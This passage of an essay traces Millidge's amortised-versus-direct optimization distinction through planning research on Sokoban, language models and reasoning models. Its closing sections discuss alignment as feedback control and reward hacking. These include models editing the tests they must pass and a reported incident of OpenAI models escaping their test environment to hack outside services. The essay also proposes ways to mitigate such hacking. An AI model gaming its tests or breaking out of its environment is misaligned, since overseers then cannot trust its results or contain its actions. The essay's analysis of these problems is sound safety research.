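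The main Sokoban results do not contradict Millidge's architectural claim, because these networks are recurrent. They run the same three layers three times before each move and carry their activations over to the next move. But Bush and colleagues also examined a Sokoban network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. The probes for box routes became more accurate over roughly the first 10 blocks, and those for the agent's path over roughly the first 16, as if each block were refining the plan from the one before. As in the recurrent networks, changing the plans changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and in two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had no successful plan by the tenth block.

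If the result holds up, a lack of recurrence limits how long a network can plan in one pass but doesn't prevent it from planning. Sokoban is unusually well suited to this kind of planning because the networks have activations for every square of the grid and a move affects only nearby squares. A plan can therefore spread across the network's map of the board, whereas most problems outside games don't come with such a map.

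### Regression and planning in language models

Millidge's own example of a possible internal optimizer came from experiments in which language models learned linear regression from examples in their input. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow the rule $y = wx$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$ without being told $w$. One method is gradient descent, which starts with a guess for $w$ and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If the guess starts at zero and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2$, one step of size $\eta$ gives the prediction

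$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. An attention layer without its usual normalisation can compute such a sum, and further layers can perform further steps. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the estimates of $w$ after three successive steps are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. A fixed-length pass can therefore include a short optimisation process.

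Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers are mesa-optimizers when they learn from examples in the input by minimising a regression error internally. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this is not agentic behaviour. Jenner and colleagues also regard this kind of learning as quite distinct from look-ahead, and point out that many studies of it measure only behaviour. That is a serious limitation, because different regression methods can give almost the same predictions. Even if the internal process is gradient descent, it improves a single estimate and involves no future actions. Its objective is limited to fitting the examples in the input.

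Planned rhymes are closer to look-ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the model represented the rhyming word in advance, though Anthropic's researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. Changing this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

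Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning a word only if its internal representation of that word affected both whether the word appeared and which words came before it. In a simple test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest usually chose "an" where it was correct. The larger models had internal features for the planned word, and suppressing these made "an" less likely.

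The results for couplets were more negative. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The rest of the second line changed too, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. When a model under the same steering was given the changed line without its last word, it was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than it was after the original line. Hanna and Ameisen found some planning of short phrases such as "in the night", but planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest model. They suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage more planning, because a model must then continue from its own words, whereas ordinary training always supplies the correct preceding text.

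In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many planning steps language models can perform in one pass. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. Given the node at the end of one branch, the model had to name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model had to trace the connections between the two ends. In training, the researchers told it only whether its final answer was right.

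A small transformer learned to do this with three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to do it with five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, managed seven steps after seeing a few examples, with its hidden reasoning switched off. The researchers counted a model as successful at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, so these figures don't imply reliable performance. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. The task also tests look-ahead more than search, because a model can trace the one correct branch back from its end without comparing it with the others.

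The failures seem to come largely from training. Some models trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight steps, while models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Saparov and colleagues, in which even small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. These networks were capable of longer plans than they learned to make when training rewarded only the final answer, whereas Millidge had expected the architecture to be the main constraint. When the researchers taught models to write out the intermediate steps, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

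## Search across many forward passes, and Millidge's later view

Millidge's postscript also considered optimizers that form across several forward passes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, and each token becomes part of the input to later passes. A conclusion from the last layer of one pass can therefore enter the first layer of the next, which provides the iteration that a single pass lacks. If a model with 60 layers writes 5,000 tokens of working, up to 300,000 layers can operate in sequence. Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. Later passes can also read the activations of earlier ones, but what layer 40 computed is available only from layer 41 upwards, so a result can return to the first layer only through a token.

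Millidge thought an optimizer of this kind would probably not form easily in ordinary text prediction, where the model would have to hide extra information in its output. But he noted that scratch-pads and external memory exist to pass information forward. In a footnote to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he described chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer, as drawing out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". He compared it to the focused attention people give to a hard problem.

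One reader had noticed that GPT-4 wrote better code when it planned first, and inferred that it could not explore a long tree of possibilities internally but could do some of that exploration through its own output. The same reader worried about planners that would get a few abstract strategies from a language model, compare their predicted outcomes, and then repeat the process for tactics and single actions. Another reader expected people to build optimizers around language models, as the 2023 program AutoGPT did by running GPT-4 in a loop.

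Researchers did build such systems, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes several. In one of them, Tree of Thoughts, a program keeps a tree of partial solutions, a language model extends them, and an evaluator picks the promising ones. Other researchers trained models on written records of searches. Stream of Search turned depth-first and breadth-first searches into text, and ASTRO did the same with MCTS. These models learn to write out a search, whereas AlphaZero's policy learns which move a search preferred. Training here amortises a search procedure, and a model that carries out the procedure is doing direct optimization.

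### How reasoning models learn to search

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of thought before they answer. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In a common version, the model might make 16 attempts at a problem, and a program checks the final answers. If four are right, training makes the tokens in those four attempts more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

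The program checks only the model's answer, but training still reinforces chains in which the model tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back, because these chains succeed more often on hard problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such behaviour arose in DeepSeek's models without anyone programming it. A reasoning model is a hybrid system in Millidge's sense because a learned policy chooses each token and the resulting chain can search. Unlike AlphaGo, a reasoning model learns when to search, which makes it closer to how Millidge describes people.

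The chains do not always search as well as they appear to. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They collected 9,696 complete chains from 14 models and used GPT-5 to convert each chain into a tree of the moves the model considered. Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more when the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget.

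The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 moves, depending on the model. Earlier research estimated that people search four to six moves deep in the same game, but it inferred depth from the moves people played, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues then tested how the models used their trees by comparing two rules for predicting the move a model chose. The first rule scored each candidate move by the position right after it. The second used the positions at the ends of the branches and assumed best play by both sides. The first rule predicted the chosen move better for every model they analysed. In the cases where only one rule was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

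They also deleted parts of the chains of three models and asked each model to choose again. Deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, while deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. When they restored only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no difference.

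This counts as search by the standard used for chess and Sokoban networks, because the models compare several candidates. It is much weaker than MCTS, which uses what it finds deep in the tree to choose the first move. The deletion test may understate the effect of the deeper analysis, since a model could have used that analysis when writing the shallow paragraphs the researchers kept. The study also covers only one game and excludes the leading proprietary models, whose developers release only summaries of the models' chains of thought.

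A model can also search without writing anything down. Cui (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Cui checked which answer the model would have given after each repetition and found that the model spread its probability over several candidates, settled on one, and then abandoned it in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The repeated layers provide the recurrence that Millidge found missing in the networks of 2022.

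### New abilities or more reliable ones

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a copy they trained by reinforcement learning. They tested both on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also doubled the length of the answers and raised the number of times the model wrote "Wait" from 0.3 to about 5.7 per answer.

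To find out which changes mattered, they had the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at points chosen by a fixed rule cut its success rate to 4.5%. So the word does not help by itself, and the trained model's advantage comes partly from when it stops to check.

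The advantage disappeared when each model had 256 attempts per problem. The original model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4%. This can happen when training mostly makes rare successes common. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so raising its success rate to one in two hardly changes the result. However, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems with the same number of attempts. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results suggested, although using the mixture required running both models for every token.

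Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves simple skills, which a model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. If training on easier problems raises a model's success at each of ten steps from 50% to 90%, its success on the whole solution rises from about 0.1% to 35%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training cannot teach a model to solve problems on which every attempt fails, but that training on a suitable sequence of problems can. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making each step more reliable can let a model regularly solve problems that it almost never solved before.

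Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had earlier argued that reinforcement learning provides something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A long attempt may yield only one bit, success or failure. Millidge replied in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026) that this bit concerns exactly what developers want, whereas most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task. In his view, reinforcement learning can therefore change a model only slightly, but very precisely, and it needs a strong model to start from. He wrote in a forum comment that developers typically use selected training data to raise success on a task from zero to 10–20%, after which reinforcement learning can raise it to about 90%.

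He also said that language models did best with simple policy-gradient methods, and that value functions and other established techniques had worked poorly. The hybrids he had predicted in 2024 arrived, but they do most of their search in text that a learned policy generates, without a separate tree-search program.

### The textbook from 2100

In another footnote to the 2022 post, Millidge argued that asking a future GPT for a textbook from 2100 containing the solution to alignment could not work "even in theory". GPT learns the distribution of the text it was trained on. That text contains no such book, only people's speculation about what one might contain. A better model would therefore reproduce the speculation more accurately and come no closer to the solution. Millidge allowed that a model might reach the right answer by misgeneralizing, but he expected this to become less likely as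 models improved.

The book's absence from the training text doesn't establish the footnote's claim that the book has a probability of zero. Almost every sum of two twelve-digit numbers is absent too, yet a model that has learned addition will give the correct total a high probability. A better version of the argument is that the model predicts what people write today. When they write a page headed "textbook from 2100", they are guessing, so an accurate model should guess as well, even if it could work out something better.

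Work on an open problem provided a partial test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

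No earlier text contained this proof, so a system built on a language model can help find correct answers that are missing from its training data. But the result does not show that imitation is enough, because developers also train models like Claude by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even if they would be unlikely in human writing. Millidge wrote in the same comments that companies certainly use Lean during this training. In Alpöge's case, a mathematician also directed the work and Lean checked the result.

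Repeated attempts are much more useful when the results can be checked. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and a checker can pick it out from the failures. Checking each part separately helps even more. If a proof has 50 lemmas and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it would need about 500 attempts if it can check each lemma before going on, but about $10^{50}$ if it can check only the complete proof. Neither method helps if the probability of success is exactly zero, but Millidge's footnote did not establish that it is.

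Millidge wondered whether each announced success had taken ten attempts, a thousand or a million. He had once spent a weekend encouraging a new model to work on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous problem in number theory. The model kept reporting promising reformulations, but he concluded that it had been going in circles. This difficulty would be worse for an alignment textbook, because nothing like Lean can check whether a proposed solution to alignment is correct. That is a better reason to doubt the plan than the book's absence from the data.

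### From easy alignment to feedback control

By February 2025, Millidge thought AI was moving away from the kind of system he had considered safest. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, he called purely amortised pretrained models "an easy case for alignment" and wrote that reinforcement learning was now producing hybrid agents. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. He thought developers could not keep such a system aligned by giving it exactly the right values at the start, and compared this to trying to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and never correcting its course.

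He proposed feedback control instead. Developers would pause between rounds of improvement to measure how far a model had drifted from its intended values, and correct it by further training or by changing its activations. For example, if each round multiplies the drift by 1.5 and the correction then removes 60% of it, the drift shrinks by 40% per round. But if the tests detect only half of the drift, the correction removes only 30%, and the drift grows by 5% per round. The proposal depends on good measurements, and it would fail if a model learned to pass the tests without being aligned.

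In April 2025, Millidge discussed this problem in *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. He traced it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent produces its own data and can drift far from human behavior. He divided hacks into high-complexity and low-complexity ones. A high-complexity hack is a peculiar trick that works in only one setting, such as a sequence of joystick movements that crashes an Atari game in a way that increases the reward. He expected larger models trained on more varied tasks to learn fewer of these. A low-complexity hack is a simple trick that works in many settings, such as editing the tests that a program has to pass.

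The second class is harder to prevent because the hack can be simpler and more rewarding than the intended solution. Millidge called good behaviour in such cases "metastable" because it can last for a while, but enough optimization will eventually push the model out of it. He admitted that he had not worried much about reward hacking before because he had overlooked this class.

His August 2026 post, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, reported that reward hacking had become worse and more sophisticated with scale. Its main example was an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked outside services, including Hugging Face, that might have held the answers. In Millidge's account, the task was impossible because the necessary files were missing, and hardly anyone was monitoring the models. He preferred to call the problem reward misspecification,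 since the models had found behaviour that their reward function favoured.

He proposed letting models appeal against impossible tasks and rewarding them for confessing to hacks. Verifiers would learn from past hacks, and auditors would check cases at random. He also wanted developers to discard the agents trained by reinforcement learning but keep records of their behaviour. Developers would label each record with its reward and whether it involved hacking, then train a new model to reproduce the behaviour that matches a given label. Users could then ask this model for a successful solution without hacking.

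The last proposal returns to his 2022 safety argument, because the final model would learn a distribution of behaviour instead of maximizing reward. Any errors in the labels would affect what it learns. If 10% of the records involve hacking and the labels catch nine out of ten hacks, about 1.1% of the records labelled honest will still contain them. Millidge acknowledged that the method would not eliminate reward hacking and offered it as one layer of defence among several.

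### Whether reward hacking shows direct optimization

Reward hacking alone does not show that a model is a direct optimizer. Like the cleaning robot that covers its lens out of habit, a model may edit tests simply because doing so earned reward in training. Much of Millidge's explanation would also apply to a policy that never plans.

Recent hacks often look more deliberate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a change from hacks that models stumbled on to hacks that follow reasoning about how someone will evaluate the answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. A model that lists ways to pass a test, predicts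 which will work and picks one is doing direct optimization, at least briefly.

The written rationale is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four-in-a-row players wrote out deep analysis that barely affected their moves, and training could likewise reinforce a habit of writing about the grader. The reasoning would be stronger evidence if deleting it stopped the hack, or if the model found a different hack when researchers blocked the first one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that smaller open models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce hacking.

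The OpenAI incident is harder to explain as habit alone. Breaking out of an environment and finding answers on an outside service takes many steps, and the models had to adapt those steps to circumstances their developers had not planned, although some of the tasks had trained them to break into or out of systems. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning made the models inclined to look for a way around a task (amortised optimization), and they worked out the particular route when they needed it (direct optimization). This planning does not show that they wanted reward for its own sake, since a model that only wanted to produce the required answer could have taken the same route.
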